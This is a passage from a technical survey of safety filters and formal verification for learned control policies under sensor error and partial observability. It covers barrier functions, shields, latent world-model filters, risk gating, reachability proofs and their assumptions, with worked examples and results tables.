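In continuous time the condition is dh/dt ≥ −αh. The filter executes the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, which is 10 m at a gap of 35 m. With α = 0.05, h may fall by at most half a metre in the next step, so the car must brake at about 6 m/s². The filter starts to slow the car at a gap of 65 m, much earlier than a switch that acts only at the last moment, so the car brakes less abruptly. If h were the gap alone, the condition would soon require harder braking than the car can manage.

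| Form | Condition for allowing the action | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The next state lies in a set from which the fallback is proven safe | State and proven set |
| Model predictive shielding | A simulated fallback reaches a safe resting state | State, obstacle positions and dynamics |
| Hamilton-Jacobi filter | The best achievable future margin is positive | State and a value function computed from the dynamics |
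| Control barrier function | The margin shrinks by no more than a fixed share | State, dynamics and a valid h |

### A cart-pole policy beyond its training horizon

Bastani tested model predictive shielding on a simulated cart-pole. The policy had to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of upright. It trained on runs of 200 steps, and in test runs of that length it kept the pole up without the shield. In unshielded runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states were safe. The cart still travelled far enough to earn a good reward, so an engineer who watched only the reward would have missed the failure. With the shield, every state was safe at both lengths.

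The shield's guarantee holds for any horizon because a machine that starts in a recoverable state stays in one. At each step, either the policy's action leads to another recoverable state or the fallback continues along a path that the shield has already checked. The fallback combines a recovery policy trained to bring the pole to rest with a linear regulator that holds it there. Only the regulator needs a proof in advance, because the simulation tests the recovery policy each time.

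The cart covered less distance with the shield than without it. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the cart hardly moved, because the shield then allowed only states in which the regulator could take over immediately. The proof for the regulator requires polynomial dynamics, and the cart-pole's dynamics are only approximately polynomial, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment.

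### When the filter has the wrong state

The cart-pole shield received the exact state. Bastani assumes accurate perception and leaves partial observability to future work. Younger assumes that each observation determines the state and includes the distance to the nearest hazard.

A small error can cause a collision if the filter acts only at the last moment. If the car's sensor overstates the gap by 3 m, a Simplex switch set for 25 m will start braking at a true gap of 24 to 22 m, and the car will hit the obstacle at 4 to 7 m/s even though the filter applied its rule correctly.

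A filter does not help with the drifting sensor described earlier, whose readings stayed near 0.02 while the machine moved towards −1, unless its designer has allowed for error in the readings. If the filter uses those readings as the position, every action passes the check and the machine still leaves the safe region.

### Barrier conditions with a margin for error

One repair is to require the barrier inequality to hold for every state that the sensor reading might represent. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) starts from an estimate and a known bound on its error, which together define a box of possible states. Suppose the car's estimated gap is 35 m and its speed 20 m/s, with errors of up to 1 m and 1 m/s. In the worst case, the gap is 34 m and the speed is 21 m/s, which reduces the margin h from 10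 m to 6.4 m and raises the braking that the filter requires from 6 m/s² to 6.8 m/s².

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a condition that a computer can check quickly without testing every possible state:

dh/dt − (a + b‖u‖) ≥ −αh

The filter computes h and its rate of change from the estimated state. The term a accounts for the error in how the machine moves by itself, and b‖u‖ accounts for the error in the effect of the action u. Both a and b grow with the error bound. For a learned camera system, the bound depends on how densely the training data cover the current situation.

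The term b‖u‖ can leave the filter without a permitted action. A stronger action normally raises h faster, but it also raises the penalty for uncertainty. If b is larger than the action's effect on h, a stronger action makes the left side of the condition smaller. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combine the condition with backup sets, which use a known fallback controller to construct a region where the machine can remain. They tested the combination in simulation and on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

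The guarantee holds only while the error bound is correct. A bound of 0.1 on the drifting sensor's error would be correct for the first ten steps and wrong for the rest of the run, and the readings would not show when this changed.

If no firm bound exists, the filter can work with a belief and limit the probability of leaving the safe region. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that a limit at each moment is much weaker than one for the whole mission, because small risks add up over a long task. It therefore extends earlier belief-based barrier functions, which limited risk only at each moment, to cover the whole mission.

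### Shields for every state that fits the history

If a system has a finite number of states, a filter can keep a list of every state that fits the observations and actions so far. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) presents filters of this kind, called shields. After each action and observation, the shield updates the list and allows only actions that are safe in every listed state. Building a shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities.

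In Refuel, one of the test problems, a rover crosses a grid from corner to corner around an obstacle. Each move uses energy, the rover can recharge only at certain stations, and its readings of position and battery are noisy. Suppose the rover's past moves and readings are consistent with a charge of either 3 or 5 units, the nearest station is three moves away, and each move uses one unit. A step away from the station would leave the rover with 2 or 4 units when it needs 4 to get there. The shield blocks that step even if a charge of 5 is far more likely, because the rover would be stranded if it had only 3.

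Carr and colleagues trained policies on six such grid problems, with and without shields. The table shows the number of violations over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six problems, for the learning algorithm REINFORCE. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
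| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

A policy that always trains behind a shield never encounters what the shield prevents, which helps explain the many violations after the shield was suddenly switched off. Some policies received the list of possible states without the shield. This helped them learn faster but did not keep them safe.

The shield guarantees zero violations only if its model includes every possible transition. If a wheel can slip and carry the rover two cells instead of one, and the model omits this, the rover's real state may be missing from the set of states the shield considers possible. Designers who only want to avoid bad states can safely include transitions that never occur, but the shield then blocks more actions. The method also relies on the problem being small and discrete. The shields for these grids took a few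 minutes to compute, but a car or a robot arm has a continuous range of states.

A shield of this kind would handle the drifting sensor correctly if its model included the drift. It would keep two candidate positions, one for the harmless push and one for the drift, and the distance between them would grow by 0.01 per step. The safe region is 2 wide, so after about 200 steps the two positions could no longer both be inside it. The shield would have to send the machine to recalibrate before then, without determining which explanation was true.

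### Calibrated errors for camera images

Continuous systems with cameras need an error bound based on measurements. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) first compresses each image into a few numbers that should depend linearly on the state. It then compares these numbers with the true state at many calibration points and fits a curve that lies above nearly all the errors. This curve is the error bound. It varies with the state, so it can be large where something blocks the camera's view and small elsewhere.

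The method then plans a path and a feedback rule together. For each step, it calculates how far earlier disturbances and vision errors could have pushed the machine from the planned path, and it keeps that range, called a tube, inside the limits. Because the feedback rule affects the tube's width, the planner can choose a longer path with better visibility. In one car park simulation, the car drove around an area where an obstruction blocked the overhead camera's view, but it drove straight through that area when the planner assumed perfect observations.

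Leeman and colleagues ran each controller 750 times on each of four simulated tasks. The table gives the share of runs that broke a limit. One comparison controller planned as if observations were perfect, and the other sought out better observations but left no safety margin.

| Task | VISION-SLS | Assumes perfect observations | No safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving point with better sensing in some areas | 0% | 9.9% | 12.3% |
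| Car with overhead camera | 1.6% | 6.5% | 55.9% |
| Quadrotor with onboard camera | 0% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Humanoid backflip, no camera | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Most of the benefit on the last two tasks came from the safety margin, since the controller that assumed perfect observations also broke no limits there. The 1.6% for the car illustrates that the guarantee holds only while errors stay within the measured bound. In a test at 500 random states, the bound covered 91.4% of the errors with 50 calibration points and 99% with 500 or 1,500. At 99% coverage per state, a path of 30 independent steps has a 26% chance of at least one error above the bound, though most such errors will be too small or too brief to matter.

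The bound is also most reliable near the calibration data. A new building or different lighting requires new calibration, but not new training. On a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, all three runs through an office stayed inside their tubes, but that result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%.

### A filter that avoided the sight of overheating

All these repairs assume that engineers know which quantities matter for safety. Some hazards, such as a spill, are easier to recognise in a picture than to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore uses a neural network to learn the state as well. Its filter uses a world model, which compresses observations into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how each action will change it.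 A classifier learns from labelled examples which latent states are failures, and reinforcement learning then approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi value function using runs that the world model predicts.

This filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy alone. On a real robot arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled sweets from an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues note that any assurance holds only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier.

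Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, tested what happens when the images do not show the hazard. In their first experiment, a simulated vehicle could drive over a hot plate but would burn if it stayed too long. An infrared camera showed the vehicle's temperature at all times, but in the colour images the burn became visible only after the vehicle had left the plate.

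The team placed the vehicle on the plate at a standstill and let each filter act. The filter trained with both cameras accelerated the vehicle off the plate before it burned. The filter trained on colour images alone kept the vehicle on the plate. Its classifier could recognise a burn only after the vehicle left the plate, so the filter had learned to treat staying there as safe, even though the vehicle burned.

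The second experiment used a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hot plate. The arm could move only up and down, and the supervised policy held the pan still, so any rescue had to come from the filter. The world models were trained on 140 recordings of a person operating the arm. In 20 trials, the colour-only filter lifted the pan three times, a failure rate of 85%. The 95% interval for the lift rate is 4% to 39%. Each trial ended when the pan was safely lifted or the filter's own classifier registered a failure, so the 85% is the share of trials without a rescue, not a measured rate of overheating.

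The main problem with the colour-only filter was its fallback controller, not late detection. On average, the filter intervened well before the wax reached the overheating threshold, though the timing varied widely. With five steps of history, its world model classified 87% of held-out states correctly and almost never labelled an unsafe state as safe. But the model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to failure, so the fallback learned not to lift it. A developer who tested only the classifier would have found the monitor somewhat cautious and missed that the fallback was useless.

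Kim and colleagues propose a test that an engineer can run before building the filter. It estimates the mutual information between an observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If one state in ten is unsafe, H(Y) is 0.47 bits. I / H(Y) is the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes. In practice, the team trains a simple classifier on the encoded images and computes a lower bound on this share from its prediction error.

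For the wax, colour images removed at least 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images removed at least 80%. The corresponding figures for the simulated vehicle were 18% and 91%. The cameras differed much less in classification accuracy, at 87% and 97% for the wax. The test does not show what information is missing or how to supply it.

Using infrared images only during training was enough to repair the fallback. The team trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image from its latent state. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials using only the colour camera. A single colour image still contained little information about temperature, and the mutual-information score of 15% was no better than before. However, the model had learned how temperature changes over time and with the arm's movements, so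 it could estimate the temperature from the history.

The repaired filter could not time its interventions precisely. It usually lifted the pan too early, while the filter that used an infrared camera during operation lifted it just before the threshold. Both experiments were deliberately simple, each with one hidden quantity that the researchers could measure, and neither provides a formal guarantee.

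*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines another weakness of latent filters, which is that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state and therefore get the same decision. Of three designs, the one with a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe and unsafe states, blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

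Two other methods allow for errors in the world model's predictions. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation, and makes the filter more cautious when the two differ. This adds little caution when the model is accurate. But if a fault leaves the readings consistent with the predictions, as the drifting sensor does, the filter does not become more cautious. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) plans for the worst transition in a calibrated set. It found that this improved safety under partial observability, provided the real transition stayed inside the set.

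### Estimating risk without a full belief

Planning with a complete belief is often too slow or needs a model that isn't available. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the belief with a narrower estimate. A network uses a short window of recent observations and actions to predict how likely each possible action is to cause a violation soon. The controller excludes actions whose predicted risk is above a limit, which was 0.25 in the glucose tests. If no action meets the limit, the controller takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

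The predicted risk also affects the choice among permitted actions. Several critics estimate each action's future reward, and the controller mixes the highest estimate Q⁺ with the lowest Q⁻:

Q = (1 − risk) × Q⁺ + risk × Q⁻

If the critics' estimates range from 2 to 10, an action with a risk of 0.05 scores 9.6 and one with a risk of 0.2 scores 8.4. Disagreement between the critics therefore lowers an action's score more when the action is riskier.

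The team, which did not build ReAP, tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller received a glucose reading and chose an insulin dose, but it could not observe meals or the delayed effect of earlier doses. The table shows average results for ten virtual patients over 14 days. Glucose below 70 mg/dL is too low.

| Controller | Adults: time in range | Adults: time too low | Adolescents: time in range | Adolescents: time too low | Computing time, adults |
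|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% | 144 s |
| Belief planning | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% | 1,351 s |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% | 83 s |
| PID, a classical feedback controller | 80.4% | 9.7% | 66.6% | 20.3% | 81 s |

Risk gating kept glucose in range longest and needed about a tenth of the computing time of belief planning. It was not always best at preventing low glucose, and results varied so much between patients that the smaller differences may not be reliable. The predicted risk agreed closely with a risk score calculated afterwards from the actual glucose, but both used the same formula, so this agreement does not test the formula against medical outcomes. In that comparison, predicted risk was above the limit in 47.6% of steps. If the predictions were for the doses actually given, as the comparison implies, no dose met the limit at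 those steps.

In a navigation task with a simulated robot, risk gating lowered the average safety cost from 110 with PPO to 37, but it also lowered the reward from 11.4 to 5.4. Some other safe-learning methods had even lower safety costs, but their rewards were close to zero or negative. In a second task, risk gating lowered the safety cost from 278 to 106 and the reward from 25.2 to 10.9.

A prediction of near-term risk can replace a belief only if danger shows up within its time window. The braking controller that planned half a second ahead failed because its last chance to stop came before it could predict the collision. Liu and colleagues set the risk limit and the penalty by hand and chose some of the inputs separately for each task, so a new machine would need its own tuning.

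### Lost performance, missing actions and shared blind spots

A wider safety margin usually reduces performance, and too wide a margin can make the machine less safe. Younger tested a learned barrier function on two simulated navigation tasks, adding a buffer around every hazard. On the easier task, widening the buffer from zero to 0.5 m reduced the share of runs with a violation from 57% to 7%. Return was highest, at 1.9, with a buffer of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. On the harder task, which had more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m but rose to 43% at 0.5 m. Each figure comes from only 30 runs.

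On the harder task, the planner more often failed to find a plan that satisfied the constraint as the buffer grew. The share of steps on which it converged with no such plan nearby rose from zero to 26%. In Younger's tests, 93% to 98% of violations followed a plan that the program had already marked as unsafe. The system had no fallback, so it executed these plans anyway.

Designs differ in what they do when no action is permitted. Carr and colleagues found that a shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action, so their shields also keep the policy out of states from which it cannot reach its goal. This prevents deadlock, but the policy may still be slow. In a pursuit game, a policy that chose at random among the permitted actions reached the exit in only 8% of runs. Risk gating always has an action available because it accepts the least risky one, but that action may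 still be dangerous.

The fallback can also fail for the same reason as the policy. If both rely on the same camera, a filter that detects the danger may still select the wrong response, as the colour-only filter did with the wax. A fallback that uses the drifting sensor to steer the machine back to zero would steer it to the wrong place.

A fallback is more independent if it needs less information. Full braking in a straight line does not require the car's exact position, although the decision to brake still depends on the measured gap. The trigger can also use separate hardware. On the machine with the drifting sensor, a mechanical switch placed far enough inside each limit could cut the power in time even if the position sensor is wrong.

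## Proving a learned control loop safe before it runs

Formal verification checks the whole control loop before the machine runs, whereas a safety filter checks each action during operation. The engineer specifies a set of starting states, a range for every disturbance and a time horizon. A program then tries to prove that no combination of starting state and disturbances can take the machine past an operating limit within that horizon. Such a proof covers infinitely many runs, which testing cannot do. However, it applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and the camera is usually the hardest part to model.

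### Bounding every state the loop can reach

The reachable set contains every state that the closed loop can enter from the given starting states. Programs can rarely compute it exactly, so they compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it, called an over-approximation. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the machine may never enter that state. Proving the loop unsafe requires a counterexample, a specific run that breaks a limit.

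The loop from the drifting-sensor example is simple enough to work by hand. At each step the machine moves by −0.5y, where y is the sensor reading, and its position x must stay within ±1:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 y(t) + d
y(t) = x(t) + e

Suppose the position x starts within ±0.1, the sensor error e stays within ±0.02 and the outside push d stays within ±0.01. The reading then lies within ±0.12 and the action within ±0.06. Adding the ranges for position, action and push gives a range of ±(0.1 + 0.06 + 0.01) = ±0.17 for the next position.

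The real range is much smaller. Substituting for y gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − 0.5e + d, so the next position lies within ±(0.05 + 0.01 + 0.01) = ±0.07. The interval calculation gave a larger range because it included impossible combinations, such as a position of 0.1 with a reading of −0.12. The excess grows with every step:

| Step | Real range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.10 | ±0.10 |
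| 1 | ±0.07 | ±0.17 |
| 3 | ±0.05 | ±0.43 |
| 5 | ±0.04 | ±1.02 |
| 10 | ±0.04 | ±8.03 |

The machine never leaves ±0.1, but the interval bound crosses the limit at step 5, so the proof fails. Splitting the starting range into ten cells and bounding each one separately delays the failure only until step 8. For a machine with four state variables, ten cells per variable would require 10,000 separate calculations.

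A better remedy is to track how the action depends on the position. Verifiers do this for a neural network by enclosing its output between two linear functions of its input. For example, a common type of network unit outputs max(0, z). If z is between −1 and 2, the output lies between the lines z and (2/3)(z + 1). At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the upper line allows 0.67. This slack shrinks as the range of z narrows, which is why splitting helps.

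In the example, the interval bound multiplied its width by 1.5 at each step, although the real loop halves every deviation. Over-approximation therefore compounds much as action errors do. If linear bounds enclosed the action to within 0.03 of −0.5y, the computed range would stay at ±0.1 however long the run.

With several state variables, the shape used to store the set also matters. If a program stores each set as an upright box and the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has twice the area. After ten such steps, the box is about 1,000 times too large, even though the real set has not grown. Engineers call this the wrapping effect.

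### What an algorithm can decide under partial observability

No algorithm can answer every question about partially observed systems. The standard model of these systems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which has finitely many states, actions and observations, and known probabilities. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a POMDP over a limited horizon is PSPACE-complete. Their paper is a standard reference in later work such as *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011). A computer can solve PSPACE-complete problems with a moderate amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time on the hardest cases. A policy may need a different response to each history, and with two possible observations per step, there are about a billion observation sequences after 30 steps.

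Without a limit on the horizon, planning is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) offers the intuition that a system with finitely many states still has infinitely many probability distributions over them, so a planner may have to search infinitely many plans before it can tell whether any works.

Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013) explain in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* that it is undecidable whether some policy succeeds with at least a given probability. The problem remains undecidable when the policy is restricted to finite memory or when a rough answer is enough. For example, if a controller gets no useful observations and its best possible chance of success is known to be either at least 99% or at most 1%, no algorithm can always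 tell which.

Safety with certainty is easier to check because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. A program can therefore replace the belief with a list of the states that fit the history, as the shields of Carr and colleagues do. A system with 20 states has infinitely many beliefs but only about a million such lists. The check always finishes, though it can take exponential time.

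More complicated goals can require more memory than the list provides. Chatterjee and colleagues construct a problem in which the system must eventually settle permanently in a region. Some policy with finite memory achieves this with probability 1, but no policy that remembers only the current list does. For goals of this kind, whether a suitable policy exists is undecidable if memory is unlimited. Their main result is that the question becomes decidable for policies with finite memory, which include every controller anyone can build.

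Guaranteeing that a machine stays safe requires bounded disturbances. Gaussian disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so no policy can keep the machine inside a bounded region with probability 1. This is why the interval example needed fixed ranges for e and d.

These results concern finding a policy, and checking a given one is easier. A finite-memory policy and a POMDP together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, so a computer can find the chance of failure by solving linear equations. But a physical machine has a continuous range of states, and its policy is usually a neural network. Verifying even the network alone is NP-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the network's size.

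### The 2026 verification competition

A yearly competition tests verification tools on policies that receive state variables instead of images. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, in which four tools worked on 12 problems, including cruise control, a quadrotor and spacecraft docking. The problems and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025, though one tool became several times faster on some problems.

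The tool CORA attempted 23 variants of these problems. It proved 14 safe or successful, found violations in 7 and left 2 unresolved. One of the 14 proofs, for a pole balanced on a cart, covers only 2.6% of the original volume of starting states, because CORA had to shrink the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds and the problem lasts ten seconds, so the bounds have to stay tight for 500 steps.

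No tool solved the original docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew until it was useless. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting velocities. On the quadrotor, CORA proved success in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes. JuliaReach could do so only from a starting range 100 times narrower in each of six variables.

Training can make a policy easier to verify. In a navigation problem with two networks of the same size, CORA took 412 seconds on the network with standard training and 2.3 seconds on the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. The networks in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so the results are weak evidence about policies the size of OpenVLA.

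### Replacing the camera with a model

No equation gives the image that a camera will record in a given state. A verifier therefore needs a perception surrogate, a model (usually a neural network) that generates images from the state. The verifier can then bound the images possible in a set of states, the actions the policy may take on those images, and the states that follow.

Early surrogates were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which take random numbers as an extra input to vary the image. These numbers have no physical meaning, so a range of them does not correspond to a range of weather or lighting. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the random input, so that the surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. On four simulated tasks, the resulting bounds on the safety margin were 1.9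 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. However, the proof then does not account for any variation between images of the same state.

Their comparison of bounding methods shows the same effect as the one-dimensional example. On a 20-step cart-pole task, plain intervals took 0.07 seconds per set of starting states and gave bounds 0.695 wide. Linear bounds took 0.81 seconds and reduced the width to 0.013. The tightest methods reduced it to 0.010 but took between 53 seconds and 15 minutes. Even with linear bounds, most of the remaining looseness in the bounds came from the images.

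*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) restores the variation as a physical quantity, the height of the sun. Its surrogate takes the state and the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees, and generates a small colour image of the road ahead. A proof for the whole range of sun heights then covers a known set of conditions.

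The test case for the verification procedure is an emergency braking benchmark. A car approaches a stationary obstacle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. One network estimates the distance from an image, and another uses that estimate and the true speed to set the brakes 20 times a second. A grid divides the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

For each cell, the program first looks for a counterexample by simulating thousands of random starts and image conditions. If it confirms even one collision, it marks the whole cell as unsafe. If it finds none, it uses forward analysis to bound the car's state step by step. If those bounds are too loose, the program tightens them and splits the cell into smaller ones. It then tries symbolic analysis, which bounds several steps together and so keeps the links between steps that step-by-step bounds lose. As a last resort, it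 uses backward analysis to compute the states from which a collision is possible and checks that the forward bound at some intermediate step contains none of them.

| Version of the benchmark | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, new procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

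The earlier method had left about 38% of the greyscale cells unresolved, and the new procedure resolved them all. It also resolved over 80% of the colour version, which had no previously published results. A cell counts as resolved whether it is proved safe or shown to be unsafe, so resolving every cell does not prove that the car is safe. In the greyscale version, more than a third of the cells contain a starting state that leads to a collision.

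Most of those collisions are physically unavoidable. The simulated car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², and in about 32% of the range of starts it is already too close to stop at that rate, so these starts lie outside the recoverable region. The controller and its vision add only a few per cent.

Backward analysis produced 3,774 of the 6,536 greyscale proofs, while symbolic analysis produced only three. The procedure resolved over 80% of the greyscale cells in 160 GPU-hours, but the remaining, harder cells took another 880. It has not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open colour cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the full colour version would take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

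The colour result also required a simpler vision network than the original benchmark's. In a separate test limited to ten GPU-hours, the program verified 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with a network of the original type and size. The simpler network was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 m compared with 0.17 m. An engineer may therefore have to choose between the policy that works best and one that a program can verify.

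### Bounding the estimation error instead

An engineer can also leave out the images and assume that the perception system's error stays within a known bound. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this with a method called RoVer-CoRe. The policy π acts on an estimate x + e, where x is the true state and e is any error within the bound. The method computes a function V, which gives the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have from a given state under the worst possible errors and disturbances. Safety filters use a similar function but also choose the best action, whereas here the policy determines the action.

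The calculation depends on a quantity called the closed-loop Hamiltonian:

H = min over d and e of ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x + e), d)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes and d is the disturbance. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the margin changes, and the minimum is taken at the error and disturbance that reduce the margin fastest. For a simple policy, the program can find this minimum exactly. For a neural network, a verifier first computes the range of actions the network could output for any estimate within the error bound. The program then takes the worst action in that range, which is pessimistic but safe.

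Lin and colleagues first applied the method to an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, steers by camera, and must stay within 10 m of the centre line for 20 seconds. They measured the vision network's errors on test images and tested how many of them the bound could include before the proof failed. An aircraft starting on the centre line was provably safe when the bound covered 99.68% of the errors, but when it covered 99.7%, the worst case took the aircraft off the runway.

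The remaining 0.32% still matters because, if the camera delivered ten images a second with independent errors, a 20-second run would have a 47% chance of at least one error above the bound, and the proof would not cover a run with such an error. The method also helped the team find better controllers. They could recompute V for other steering gains in about two seconds each and choose gains that stayed safe at 99.7%.

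The second study concerned a lunar rover that estimates its position from camera images. In the dark, the error in each coordinate may grow by 0.1 m every second. Switching on the headlights resets the error but uses a lot of energy. For each state, the team computed how long the rover could safely drive without lights, then used the results to build a rule that switches them on only when necessary. The rule switched the lights on slightly earlier for a neural network than for the planning program it had learned to imitate.

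For comparison, the team estimated the unsafe states by simulating 10,000 runs from each point of a grid, with random errors in each run. The simulations missed many unsafe states that RoVer-CoRe found. A collision may require errors that push the rover the same way at every step, and random sampling seldom produces such a sequence.

Lin and colleagues also compared RoVer-CoRe with NNV 2.0, a widely used tool that propagates sets step by step. Both computed the states from which a rover with a neural-network policy might hit a single obstacle.

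| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

The figures are volumes in m²·rad, and a smaller one means the method classified fewer states as possibly unsafe. The ratio grows with the horizon because NNV encloses its set in a new box at every step, which produces the wrapping effect. RoVer-CoRe avoids this by storing V on a fixed grid, but such a grid is practical only for a few state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points and six need a trillion.

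### How wrong the sensor model may be

Engineers often cannot predict how large a sensor's errors will be after a year of use. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, therefore compute how much error a given policy can tolerate. The engineer sets the largest acceptable loss in the policy's value, meaning its expected total reward. The method then finds the largest δ for which the loss stays acceptable even if every observation probability in the model is wrong by up to δ.

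A larger δ permits every deviation a smaller one permits, so the worst-case value never rises as δ grows. The program can therefore find the answer by bisection. It tries δ = 0.5, keeps the half of the range that must contain the answer, and repeats. About 24 repetitions locate δ to within one ten-millionth.

The tolerance varies greatly between tasks. The table shows δ for three standard test problems. In Tiger, the policy listens at two doors to work out which one hides a tiger. In RockSample, a rover checks rocks with a noisy sensor. In Baby, the policy uses a baby's crying to decide when to feed the baby.

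| Problem | 5% loss | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| RockSample | 0.141 | 0.706 | 1 |
| Baby | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |

In the usual version of Tiger, listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. If that falls to 83.5%, the policy can lose a quarter of its value. In RockSample, even the worst permitted sensor lowers the policy's value by only 35%, so the policy evidently does not depend much on the sensor.

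Kraske and colleagues distinguish a sensor whose errors follow one fixed pattern from one whose errors may also depend on the history, such as a sensor that degrades during a run. The tolerance for history-dependent errors can be computed in polynomial instead of exponential time and is never larger than the tolerance for fixed errors, so an engineer can use it as a cautious value for both cases.

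The method works for models with tens of thousands of states, but it does not allow observations that the original model treats as impossible, so it does not cover a camera that produces an entirely new kind of image. Value is also an average, so a policy can keep most of its value and still occasionally fail badly. To assess safety, an engineer would have to define the reward so that the value measures the chance of failure.

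### What a proof covers

Each of these proofs depends on assumptions about the sensor, the machine and the length of the run.

| Proof | Sensor | Machine | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition problems | The policy receives exact state variables | Known equations | Up to 20 s for those solved |
| Braking car | The surrogate can generate every image | Brakes respond exactly as the model predicts | 11.9 s |
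| Taxiing aircraft | Errors stay within a fixed bound | Constant speed of 5 m/s | 20 s |
| Lunar rover | Errors grow no faster than a fixed rate | Constant speed of 1 m/s | 5 s |

The horizon matters least for the braking car, because each proof ends with the car stopped, and it can stay stopped. The taxiing proof covers 100 m of runway and does not rule out the aircraft leaving the runway a second later.

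The assumption about images is the hardest to justify. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera it replaces, and they trained and tested it on images from a driving simulator. The procedure completely resolved only the greyscale benchmark, which uses an older GAN that matched the simulator's images poorly. That GAN scored 0.449 for structural similarity, where identical images score 1, while the new colour surrogate scored 0.823.

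Geng and colleagues compared the machine's motion in runs with their surrogate and runs with the simulator's own images. The two differed by less than 1% of the state range on average in three simple simulated tasks, and by 4.5% in the braking task. A proof with a margin smaller than this difference might not hold for the system it is supposed to describe.

For simple scenes, a surrogate can be exact. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) treat an image as a set of objects that each rotate or shift as the state changes, and compute guaranteed bounds on every pixel. This works for a drawn pendulum or a two-link arm. It would be much harder for a street, because someone would have to specify every object and how its appearance can change.

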